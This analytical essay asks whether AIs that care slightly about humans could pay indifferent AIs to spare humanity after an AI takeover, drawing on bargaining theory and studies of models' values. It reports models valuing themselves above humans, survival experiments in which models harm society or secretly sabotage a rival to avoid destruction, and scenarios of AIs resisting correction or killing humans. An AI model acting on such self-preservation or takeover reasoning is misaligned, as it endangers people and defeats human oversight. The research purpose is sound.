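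One advantage of shared values is that any AIs that cared about humans would together hold more resources. If 100 AIs with equal resources were made up of 20 copies each of five models, the copies of a single caring model would hold a fifth of all resources. If the 100 AIs were independent, usually only one or two would care. This difference hardly matters if the AIs are patient, because a caring AI with one percent of all resources could compensate the rest for a month's delay with about one part in 600 million of what it has. If all the AIs discounted the future at 10 percent a year, the same AI would have to give the others about 80 percent of its resources, whereas 20 copies with a fifth of all resources would have to give about 3 percent of theirs. A population of copies is therefore less likely than a population of many different AIs to include any that care, but more likely to include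 caring AIs with enough resources to compensate impatient ones.

### What present models say they value

Researchers have begun to measure what language models value, mostly by making them choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 23 models. Each time, the model had to answer A or B. The researchers varied the order of the options and counted how often a model preferred each outcome. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best fitted the choices, using

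P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should pick each half the time. If the gap equals one combined standard deviation, it should pick the better one about 84 percent of the time. The choices were surprisingly consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

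To compare lives, the researchers varied the number N of each item offered and fitted a utility curve, U = a ln N + b. Two quantities are an even trade when their utilities are equal. On this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

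Mazeika and colleagues call this a degree of selfishness, but a selfish AI can still care about humans. If human survival took only a billionth of all resources, an AI that valued itself a thousand times as much as a human would still give people far more weight than they needed to survive.

The shape of the curve may matter more than the ranking. With a logarithmic curve, going from one survivor to 100 is worth as much as going from 80 million to 8 billion. Nobody tested models on quantities like these with a bargain in mind, but an AI that really had such preferences would give up a lot to save a few people and comparatively little to save everyone else.

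*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measurements stay the same when the model is doing another task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 50. They did this either with just the question in front of them or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The trade-offs were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the monetary value the models put on a human life nearly doubled from one context to another.

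Human life and self-preservation were among the least stable topics. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that researchers should report such values together with the context that produced them. Their study doesn't show whether the context changed the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wanted to hear.

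A factor of two or three in an exchange rate matters little to a bargain when humans need only a billionth of all resources. A reversal in how a model ranks a human death against a change to an AI is more worrying, because it suggests that the model's apparent care might depend on the task it is doing.

Other experiments put a model's survival in conflict with people's welfare. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, placed 11 models in simulated scenarios where they could use permitted resources, cooperate, or take a forbidden resource that humans critically needed. The models behaved very differently. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) combines 10 AI roles, 20 fields and 5 kinds of crisis into 1,000 cases in which a model must either accept its destruction or harm society. In one case, an AI that allocates medical resources can secretly alter the test results of a more efficient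 rival. A simple prompt meant to discourage the harmful choice had a limited effect.

### A taste for AI-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) tested whether language models favour text written by models. The models chose between items, including products and academic papers, based on descriptions written by either a human or a model. They mostly chose the items with model-written descriptions. The paper warns that AI agents making economic decisions could end up discriminating against humans in general.

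This could harm people who compete with AI for work, but it is weak evidence about whether models value human lives, since a reader can prefer one style of writing and still value the lives of people who write differently. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. The models seem to share a preference for a style rather than a loyalty to themselves.

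### Similar answers from different companies

Several of the studies also suggest that models from different developers are less independent than one would expect from the number of models. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that 20 leading models from ten providers had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models' value profiles with those of humans and finds that most leading models are closest to the same human type, which is at the socially approved extreme.

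The wide differences that Mohammadi and Yavari observed are evidence against convergence, so models may share general values and still act differently under pressure. If AIs do converge, probably nearly all of them will care about humans or nearly all won't, so a caring minority is less likely than it would be among independent AIs.

Developers reward models for giving socially approved answers, which could explain these answers even if the models don't care about humans. An indifferent AI that had learned what people like to hear could answer the same way as a caring one, and on most of the questions in these studies, the model gives up nothing by choosing the humane option. *AI Revealed Preferences* partly avoids this problem by making models carry out the tasks they choose. It also cites earlier work that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. But a preference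 for one task over another reveals little about what an AI would give up for human lives.

No current test can settle what a far more capable AI would want after years of further training and self-modification. *Utility Engineering* provides some indirect evidence. It found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and that this aversion was greater for stronger preferences. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. If later AIs did resist them, strong care for humans would be fairly safe from revision, but a faint preference of the kind Christiano has in mind would be much less safe.

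## What a bargain gives a caring minority

In the ten-AI scenario, suppose the caring AI owns 1 percent of all resources and the nine indifferent AIs own the rest. Keeping humans alive would take a billionth of all resources, the upper end of Christiano's range. The caring AI cares only slightly about humans, and would give up at most a millionth of all resources to save them, which is one ten-thousandth of what it owns. Suppose also that all ten AIs know these figures and that any deal they make is binding.

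It is easiest to count in billionths of all resources. The survival cost, c, is then 1, and the caring AI's willingness to pay, v, is 1,000. Let the nine bargain as a single bloc and bear the whole survival cost. If they receive a payment t, they gain t − c and the caring AI gains v − t. Any payment between 1 and 1,000 leaves both sides better off than no deal would. The Nash bargaining solution is the payment that maximises

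(v − t) × (t − c)

The two sides' gains have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when the gains are equal. This makes the payment (v + c) / 2, or 500.5. Each side gains 499.5, and humans survive.

Greater bargaining power would get the bloc a higher payment, but it wouldn't change what happens to humans. The payment is pv + (1 − p)c, where p is the bloc's bargaining power. Even at p = 0.99, the caring AI pays about 990 and still prefers the deal to a world without people.

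The nine might also bargain separately, and each would have to agree. The Nash solution then maximises the product of ten gains instead of two, so the surplus of 999 billionths splits ten ways. Each of the nine loses a ninth of a billionth by sparing humans and receives about 100 billionths, or 900 times its loss. The caring AI gives up nearly twice as much as it would to a single bloc, because it needs nine parties to agree instead of one.

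| Who bargains with the caring AI | Total payment (billionths) | Caring AI's gain (billionths) |
|---|---|---|
| One bloc with equal bargaining power | 500.5 | 499.5 |
| Nine separate AIs | 900.1 | 99.9 |
| One bloc with 99 percent of the bargaining power | 990 | 10 |
| 999 separate AIs | 999 | 1 |

Humans survive in every row, but by the last row the caring AI gains almost nothing. Even a small loss from negotiating could then prevent the deal, and real negotiators may bluff or hold out for more.

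Most of what the caring AI gives up in the bargain goes to AIs that don't care about humans. If it has a fixed budget of 1,000 for everything it does for humans and gives 900 to the other nine AIs, it has only 100 left to improve people's lives.

The caring AI can strike this bargain without a majority, as long as v exceeds c and it has enough resources to trade, which here means at least a billionth of all resources.

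Without side payments, the other nine AIs would outvote the caring one, because sparing humans would leave them slightly worse off. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that a minority values highly, even if the majority doesn't especially value them itself. The caring AI would do much better if it could trade for votes. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) points out that small parties in legislatures already support several government bills in return for the one policy they care about most. With ten equal votes, the caring AI would need only five of the other nine for a majority. Since any five would do, the nine might undercut one another until the payment was close to what they would lose by sparing humans.

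If several AIs care about humans, each would prefer that another one gave the help. Mohseni finds that when AIs give to humans independently, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. This is a serious problem if humans need large gifts. It matters less for survival, because one AI may be able to give all that humans need to survive, and the caring AIs could also sign a deal among themselves to split the contribution.

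The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another way to divide the gains, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the example with one bloc, each side could gain at most 999, so the caring AI again hands over 500.5. The two solutions differ if something limits what the caring AI can hand over. If the limit were 501, Nash's amount would stay at 500.5, because removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky amount would fall to about 334, because the limit roughly halves the most the bloc could gain, but humans would survive under either solution.

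### Merging into one agent

The AIs could also merge into a single agent that pursues all their goals, instead of trading with one another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build or buy one machine to act for both of them, such as two nations or a couple buying a household robot. He proves that if a policy can't be improved for one party without making it worse for the other, it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. If the parties agree about the facts, they only have to bargain over the weights.

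The same approach works for AIs that merge. Suppose the merged agent gives the caring AI's goal a weight of w and its most heavily weighted goal a weight of W. If each goal benefits in direct proportion to the resources spent on it, the agent does best by spending any spare resources on the goal with weight W. It therefore keeps humans alive if

w × v > W × c

If weights are proportional to resources, the caring AI gets 0.01 and each of the others gets 0.11. The left side is then 10 and the right side is 0.11, so humans survive easily. But if the others shared a single goal with a weight of 0.9995, and the caring AI had a weight of 0.0005, the left side would be 0.5 and the right side almost 1. The merged agent would let humans die, even though v is still a thousand times c and a side payment would have saved them.

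The caring AI would probably refuse either merger because it would lose the 1 percent of all resources that it owned. The merged agent would keep humans alive, which is worth a millionth of all resources to the caring AI, but would spend everything else on other goals. The caring AI might insist on equal weights and a fixed division of resources instead. The merger could also work if the goals had diminishing returns. With logarithmic returns, for example, the agent would give each goal a share of resources equal to its weight. Under either arrangement, humans survive if v exceeds c, as they do with side payments.

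Merging has another danger if the AIs disagree about the facts. Critch shows that fixed weights are generally inefficient in that case. The machine should judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and over time it should give more weight to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. This is similar to settling a bet, and each party can accept the terms because it expects its own predictions to be better.

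A caring AI that predicted badly could lose its influence this way. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.01 in a merger with logarithmic returns, so that its weight can fall a thousandfold before the merged agent stops protecting humans. If the caring AI keeps giving a 50 percent chance to whatever happens next, while the others give it 60 percent, its weight relative to theirs falls by a sixth with each observation. After 38 observations, its weight would be low enough for the merged agent to let humans die. AIs that shared all their evidence might disagree too little for this to happen, and the weights don't shift at all if their beliefs are the same.

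### Caring by an amount, a share or a weight

How much an AI would give up for human survival could depend on its wealth in different ways. It might give up no more than a fixed amount, like the AI described earlier that would trade everyone's lives for eight million stars. That AI would let people die if saving them took a billionth of all resources, which is about 20 galaxies.

Another AI might be willing to give up a fixed share of what it owns, such as a ten-thousandth. The size of the universe then makes no difference, because the amount the AI would give up grows with its wealth. A third might weigh human welfare against an insatiable goal. The amount it would give up depends on how much it could do for that goal with the resources humans need.

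In a discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader disagreed with Greenblatt over *slight care*, arguing that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents always buys peaches, rather than buying apples one percent of the time. Likewise, an AI that would rather have one more galaxy than a living Earth would take the galaxy, even if it already had billions. The reader thought slight care would be enough only if the AI also had something like a taste for variety or strongly diminishing returns from its other goals.

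Greenblatt replied that he had meant an AI that really would spend between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources on humans when it had to choose. He would call the peaches and apples case a slight preference. He thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But he accepted that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would have no reason to favour the humans who already existed. The reader still thought care in proportion to wealth describes humans better than it describes AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

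Greenblatt defines slight care in a way that almost guarantees it is enough, as long as keeping humans alive requires giving up as little as he thinks. But this definition also makes slight care less likely. The doubtful part is then his estimate that AIs are 85 percent likely to have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, because that motivation has to persist when the AIs have the chance to gain whole galaxies.

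The reader also pointed out that an AI may have many chances to change its mind while it carries out a long plan. If it decided in favour of humans 99 percent of the time, and a single decision against them were fatal, humans would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. A binding deal would help, because the AI would have to decide in their favour only once.

### How much alignment humans would need

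Mohseni models an AI that weighs human welfare against another goal. The AI's payoff is

(1 − α) × G + α × u

where G is how much the AI achieves of its own goal and u is the human payoff. The weight α runs from 0, for an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, to 1, for an AI that cares about nothing else. If the AI doesn't need humans, G = κ(1 − x), where x is the human share of all resources and κ is how much the AI achieves with each unit of resources. An AI that still depends on people achieves only a fraction of this if they get too little to keep working.

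| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The human share of all resources |
| κ | The AI's capability: what it achieves of its own goal per unit of resources |
| α | The AI's alignment: the weight it gives to the human payoff |
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human support |
| x̄ | The share humans need to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure |
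| b | The human payoff before AI, about 0.632 |
| x_h | The share that would restore that payoff |
| δ | The fraction of their earlier payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could achieve |

Consider an AI that no longer needs humans at all, so that θ = 1. If it leaves them a share x_h, it gives up κx_h of its own goal and gains a human payoff of b. It weights the loss by 1 − α and the gain by α. A share of x_h or more can therefore make it better off only if αb is at least (1 − α)κx_h, which rearranges to

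α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b)

A larger share doesn't make this easier, because Mohseni assumes that each extra unit of resources does no more for humans than the one before. The bound holds however the parties bargain, because it follows only from the requirement that the AI end up better off than if it kept everything.

At κ = 1,000,000, an AI that had to leave humans 1 percent of all resources would need α to be at least 0.99994. An AI that had to leave them a billionth would need only about 0.0016. Mohseni considers only the share that restores humans' pre-AI standard of living, but the same calculation works for survival if the AI values survival as highly. If it valued survival a tenth as much, it would need α to be about 0.016 to leave humans a billionth.

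| What humans get | α needed if κ is a million | If κ is a billion | If κ is a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of all resources | 0.99994 | 0.99999994 | 0.99999999994 |
| A millionth | 0.61 | 0.9994 | 0.9999994 |
| A billionth | 0.0016 | 0.61 | 0.9994 |

This explains much of the gap between optimists about human survival and pessimists about human welfare, who could both be right about the same AI. Christiano and Greenblatt are thinking of shares near the bottom of the table or below it, while people who expect humans to need a noticeable share of all resources are thinking of shares near the top.

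Mohseni warns that the individual values of α mean little, because they depend on the units used for the two payoffs. If κ were a million, the caring AI in the ten-AI example would have an α of about 0.61, which makes it sound mostly devoted to humans, but it would give up only a ten-thousandth of its holdings for them. The comparison between rows is more reliable. In any units, the ratio of α to 1 − α must be ten million times as high for humans to get 1 percent as for them to get a billionth, if the AI values the two outcomes equally.

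The table also supports the reader's point about peaches and apples. As κ grows, an AI needs more and more alignment to leave humans even a billionth. Mohseni shows that the alignment needed approaches 1 if the AI's goal is insatiable, by which he means that further resources become worth more and more to the AI relative to their worth to humans. He tried 16,384 combinations of settings, including many in which the AI still depended on humans. About 42 percent of the combinations needed an α between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none needed an α that high when it didn't. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

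Humans could also become more productive. If their output per unit of resources grew as fast as the AI's, the alignment needed would stay below some fixed level less than 1. As noted earlier, technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, but this limit is less strict for survival than for living well.

Mohseni also considers an AI that cares partly about a substitute for human welfare. If a fraction ψ of its care is for the human payoff itself and the rest is for a substitute of constant value, its effective alignment is αψ / (1 − α + αψ). With α at 0.5 and ψ at 0.1, this is about 0.09. If κ is a million, that is far too low for humans to get 1 percent of all resources but more than enough for them to get a billionth. But the substitute in this formula takes up no resources, unlike the imitation humans that Soares worries about.

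People may also want to be able to correct an AI, which could require a high degree of alignment even if the AI's goals were limited. The better their corrections work, the more the AI loses by allowing them. In Mohseni's model, the AI's degree of alignment, α, would have to be at least 0.91 if humans put a tenth of their weight on control, nothing else could make up for losing it, and any correction would make the AI lose everything it wanted. Humans could therefore survive under AIs that would never let them regain control.

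His bound treats the AIs as a single party. If AIs with different values can make side payments, only the AI that pays for human survival has to meet the bound. The others can have an α of zero, at least until competition changes who holds the resources.

### Paying others to act on one's values

A caring AI that offers indifferent ones something in return for sparing humans would be making a kind of trade that people occasionally make already. Ord uses the term "moral trade" for trade that happens because the parties have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each considers the other's sacrifice well worth their own. Victoria could also pay people to stop eating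 meat, which would be closer to the AI case because she would gain morally and they would gain only money.

Trade can work even between parties who want opposite things. Ord describes two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000, one to a gun-rights charity and the other to a gun-control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so both do better by giving the money to Oxfam. A caring AI could also reach a deal with an AI that wanted humans dead. Suppose the hostile AI would give up 300 billionths of all resources to have humans killed, and the caring AI would give up 1,000 billionths to prevent it. Both would be better off if the caring AI gave the hostile one 600 billionths in exchange for sparing humans.

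Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could bargain with the majority to improve it, if the majority had to give up little to do so.

Forethought thinks two parties would gain little from trade if both wanted as many resources as possible for different uses, because most resources would be worth about as much to one as to the other. This could be true of most of the ten AIs' resources. Human survival is an exception, since the caring AI values one planet far more than the others do. A deal could save everyone alive, but it would improve the caring AI's position by less than a hundredth of a percent.

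Human history gives only modest support to the idea that such deals will happen. Ord notes that people do strikingly little moral trade and have almost no institutions for it. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as VotePair let people in different states swap votes. Some sites closed for fear of prosecution, though a court later ruled that vote swapping was legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it shut down before anyone could trade. Forethought expects superintelligent AIs to have fewer such problems because they could write ironclad contracts and search tirelessly for deals, but nobody can test this yet.

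The timing of a deal could matter as much as the ability to write contracts. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares some deals to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes the house. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which nobody makes early agreements, one power pulls ahead, and it is then too late for the losers to negotiate.

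The ten AIs could face the same problem. Suppose one of them will end up with everything, and each has an equal chance. If the caring AI waits and loses, it will have nothing to offer. Beforehand, it can promise each of the others a small share of all resources if it wins, in return for a promise to spare humans if they win. Each of the others has a 10 percent chance of having to spare humans and a 10 percent chance of collecting its share, so it gains if the share is larger than the resources needed to spare humans. The caring AI has a 10 percent chance of having to give all nine their shares and a 90 percent chance of losing to an AI that has promised to spare humans. It gains if each share is smaller than the most it would give up to save humans. As before, a share between 1 and 1,000 billionths would suit everyone, but the winner would have to keep its promise after gaining all the power.

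A buyer also has to trust that the seller wouldn't have done the same thing without the trade, which Ord calls "counterfactual trust". Victoria has to trust that Paul wasn't going to become a vegetarian anyway, and a contract can't guarantee that. Similarly, an indifferent AI might already be planning to leave Earth alone because it has better sites for its industry elsewhere. If the caring AI would give it something in return for sparing humans, the indifferent AI has a reason to hide this plan.

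## How war, races and hidden information could prevent a deal

The ten AIs would lose almost nothing if they all paused for a month to keep humans alive. An AI that paused alone could lose much more, because the other nine would keep growing. Suppose the ten start with equal industries that grow at the same rate, and each ends up with a share of the universe proportional to its industry's size when the race ends. The table shows how much of its eventual share an AI would lose by pausing.

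| Who pauses, and how fast AI industry doubles | Loss from three days' pause | Loss from a month's pause |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, doubling every year | 0.5% | 5% |
| One AI, doubling every month | 6% | 47% |
| One AI, doubling every week | 24% | 95% |
| All ten together | 1 part in 600 billion | 1 part in 60 billion |

The caring AI in the earlier bargain would give up at most one ten-thousandth of its holdings. If it paused alone for three days, it would lose more than fifty times that much, even in the slowest of these races. The pause would also be useless if the other nine AIs overheated the planet anyway.

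For this reason, Christiano's reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* names conflict between powerful AIs as the most likely cause of human death after a takeover. AIs at war might have to grow as fast as possible or seize what humans live on, even if a delay of a few days would not matter to the AIs as a group. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on fighting. If the AIs are in a massive industrial race and can't coordinate, any AI that tried to keep humans alive might lose a substantial fraction of its resources.

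Soares doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. That would shorten the race but leave the caring AI with nothing to offer unless it had already made a deal.

If the caring AI pays the others to pause, all ten can do better than they would by racing. But each of the other nine would do better still by taking the payment and racing while the rest paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating whatever the others do, but if everyone cheats, they all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

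### Why rational AIs might fight

Political scientists have studied why states fight when both sides would be better off with a settlement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two people who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each person, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

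In general, if side A would win a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace if A's share is between

p − cA and p + cB

If both sides would lose something by fighting and they can divide the prize freely, there is always a range of deals that both prefer to war. Fearon considers three reasons why rational parties might fail to reach such a deal: they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they can't commit to a deal, or they can't divide what they are fighting over.

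The bargaining range between AIs would be narrower than a human observer might expect. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, 2022) point out that a conflict that is harmful by human standards may not be harmful by the AIs' standards. The indifferent AIs would not count human deaths as a loss, and an industry that doubles every few months could soon replace whatever was destroyed.

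Private information can leave no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. If both people in Fearon's example are certain they would win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy them both. Rational parties with the same information should agree about the odds, but sharing information can be difficult. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's forces. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims that its forces were strong, and Japan might have lost its advantage by explaining how it planned to win.

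In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to war between humans and AIs of roughly equal power. He expects them to misjudge each other because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. AIs might misjudge each other for the same reasons. An AI that knew a secret way into its rival's computers couldn't prove it without giving the rival a chance to fix the vulnerability.

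The second cause can lead to war even if both sides know everything. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are evenly matched, and each would lose a tenth of all resources in a war. A is about to improve itself, and next month it will have an 80 percent chance of winning. B can expect 50 − 10 = 40 percent of all resources if it fights now, but only 20 − 10 = 10 percent if it fights next month, so A would then have to leave it no more than 10 percent. Both would prefer an equal split to a war today, but B attacks because A can't bind itself to honour the split once it is stronger. Fearon argues that a declining state fights more from fear of the peace it will later have to accept than from fear of an attack.

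A could try to compensate B in advance, but most of what A could offer is in the distant future, and B would have to trust A to hand that over too. This problem could be severe among AIs. Goldstein notes that more data and computing power sometimes cause sudden jumps in ability, and that an AI might improve itself repeatedly.

A large advantage from striking first can also prevent a deal. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 80 percent of the time, and war does each side harm equal to a tenth of what is at stake. Each side can then expect 70 percent from a surprise attack, so neither will accept less, and they can't both have 70 percent. They also can't rely on punishing a cheat later, since the victim may no longer exist. Fearon doubts that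 this alone has caused many wars between states. He finds that even in July 1914, European leaders did not think that every possible agreement would leave one side wanting to attack. AIs that could disable one another in seconds might have more reason to think so.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three explanations, because the sides can usually make payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem, because two sides could agree to toss a coin for something they can't divide, but the loser might fight anyway. Human survival is close to indivisible, but an AI that cares about humans and has other resources can still trade those resources for it if the other AIs will keep the deal.

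Humans would be in great danger if the AIs did fight. Humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the superintelligences are aligned, according to *The polarity problem*. States at war sometimes spare each other's civilians because each has civilians of its own. Goldstein warns that this restraint may be missing between AIs and humans, since AIs may have no civilians or cities. In a war among AIs, an AI indifferent to humans would have none it wanted to protect, so its enemies couldn't persuade it to spare humans by promising to do the same.

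### AIs that can read each other's code

States have trouble keeping promises because no higher authority enforces their deals. AIs might be able to get around this problem by showing one another the code that will make their decisions. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this idea using a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One very short program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

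This agreement breaks if the two programs differ by a single character. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that search for proofs instead. One of them cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. No defector can take advantage of it. But it isn't obvious what happens when the program meets a copy of itself, since each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 percent guessed that both copies would defect.

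If k is large enough, they cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true, which meets the theorem's condition. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

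The same reasoning leads two copies of a friendlier-sounding program to defect against each other. This program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. A proof that both copies defect would make both defect, and this is enough to guarantee that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could have the same problem if they cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. AIs that had left each other alone out of uncertainty might likewise turn on each other once they could read each other's code.

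The ten AIs could use programs of the first kind to make a self-enforcing deal for human survival. Each would leave humans alone and make its payments if it could prove that the others would do their part.

This would work only if each AI could read all of another's code and be sure that the code controlled the other's factories and weapons. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls full inspection a strong assumption. In practice, an AI may only be able to question another AI, or may know little more than the other's model family. In the paper's two-player prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible, so partial inspection might still help.

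Practical attempts have been less encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Superintelligent AIs would presumably do better than the human programmers who wrote those entries, but the tournament programs were far simpler than an AI whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. AIs that couldn't prove things about one another might instead build a simpler system together and put it in charge of protecting humans, though in the middle of a race they might not have enough time or trust to build it.

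### Commitments made too early

An AI that can commit to a deal can also commit to refusing one. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AIs that choose actions purely for their consequences could have the same incentive, because each gains by committing before the others, who must then adapt. In his example, two AIs rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war.

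The same thing could happen in a bargain for human survival. Suppose again that the caring AI can hand over at most 501 billionths of all resources. If the indifferent bloc has bound itself to refuse anything below the Nash amount of 500.5, and the caring AI has bound itself to pay no more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky amount of about 334, there is no deal and humans die, even though any payment between 1 and 501 billionths would have made both sides better off.

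*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even intelligent AIs might not avoid this, because an AI has a reason to commit before it has thought the matter through. Others may already be adapting to what they learn about it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one. It would be less serious if the caring AI were willing to give up far more for human survival than the other AIs would lose by allowing it, since many different demands would still be compatible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on making commitments safer by restricting them in ways that are guaranteed not to harm any party.

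### One AI can kill, but all must refrain

Until there is a deal, humans survive only if every AI that could kill them chooses not to, so a small risk from each AI can become a large risk from the group. For illustration, if 20 AIs each independently had a 2 percent chance of killing all humans before a deal, the chance that none of them would do so is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent.

Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one will care. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of caring, a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and a 97 percent chance of doing neither. The probability that at least one of n AIs cares and none kills everyone is then 0.98ⁿ − 0.97ⁿ.

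| Number of AIs | Nobody kills all humans | Somebody cares and nobody kills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 5% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% |
| 40 | 45% | 15% |
| 100 | 13% | 9% |

With these figures, the chance of a bargain is highest at about 40 AIs. It then falls because the growing risk that one of them would kill humans outweighs the growing chance that one would bargain for human survival. Greenblatt similarly argues that when AIs try to take power, the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one would benefit from killing a great many people, for instance with a pandemic.

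The risks might not be independent. If all 20 AIs were copies of one model with the same goals and information, they might all spare humans or all try to kill them, and the overall risk could be close to 2 percent. AIs that wanted humans alive could also guard them. An offer to pay for human survival would give each indifferent AI a small reason not to kill anyone and to stop others from doing it, but only if the AI knew about the offer in time and believed the buyer would pay.

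### Hidden valuations

In the earlier bargains, everyone knew how much the caring AI was willing to give up and how much the others would lose. If each side knows only its own figure, the caring AI has a reason to understate how much it cares, and the indifferent AIs have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

Suppose the indifferent bloc would lose 1 billionth of all resources by sparing humans. It doesn't know the caring AI's willingness to pay and thinks that anything from 0 to 1,000 billionths is equally likely. If it can make one final demand t, it expects to gain

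(t − 1) × (1 − t / 1,000)

The indifferent AI's expected profit is its profit if the caring AI accepts, multiplied by the probability that it accepts. A demand of 500.5 maximizes this. The caring AI then refuses about half the time, and humans die, although some deal would have benefited both sides in 99.9 percent of all cases. If the caring AI made the final offer instead, it could offer slightly more than 1, and the deal would almost always succeed.

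The bloc could lower its demand after a refusal, but then even an AI that cared a lot about humans would have a reason to refuse at first. The two sides might still reach a deal, provided nobody killed the humans while they bargained.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can solve this problem in general. In their setting, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either valuation might be higher. If both are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises them, no procedure can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade. For example, if each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, a trade is worthwhile half the time. Under the procedure that produces the largest average gain, they trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least $25 higher than the seller's, which happens 28 percent of the time.

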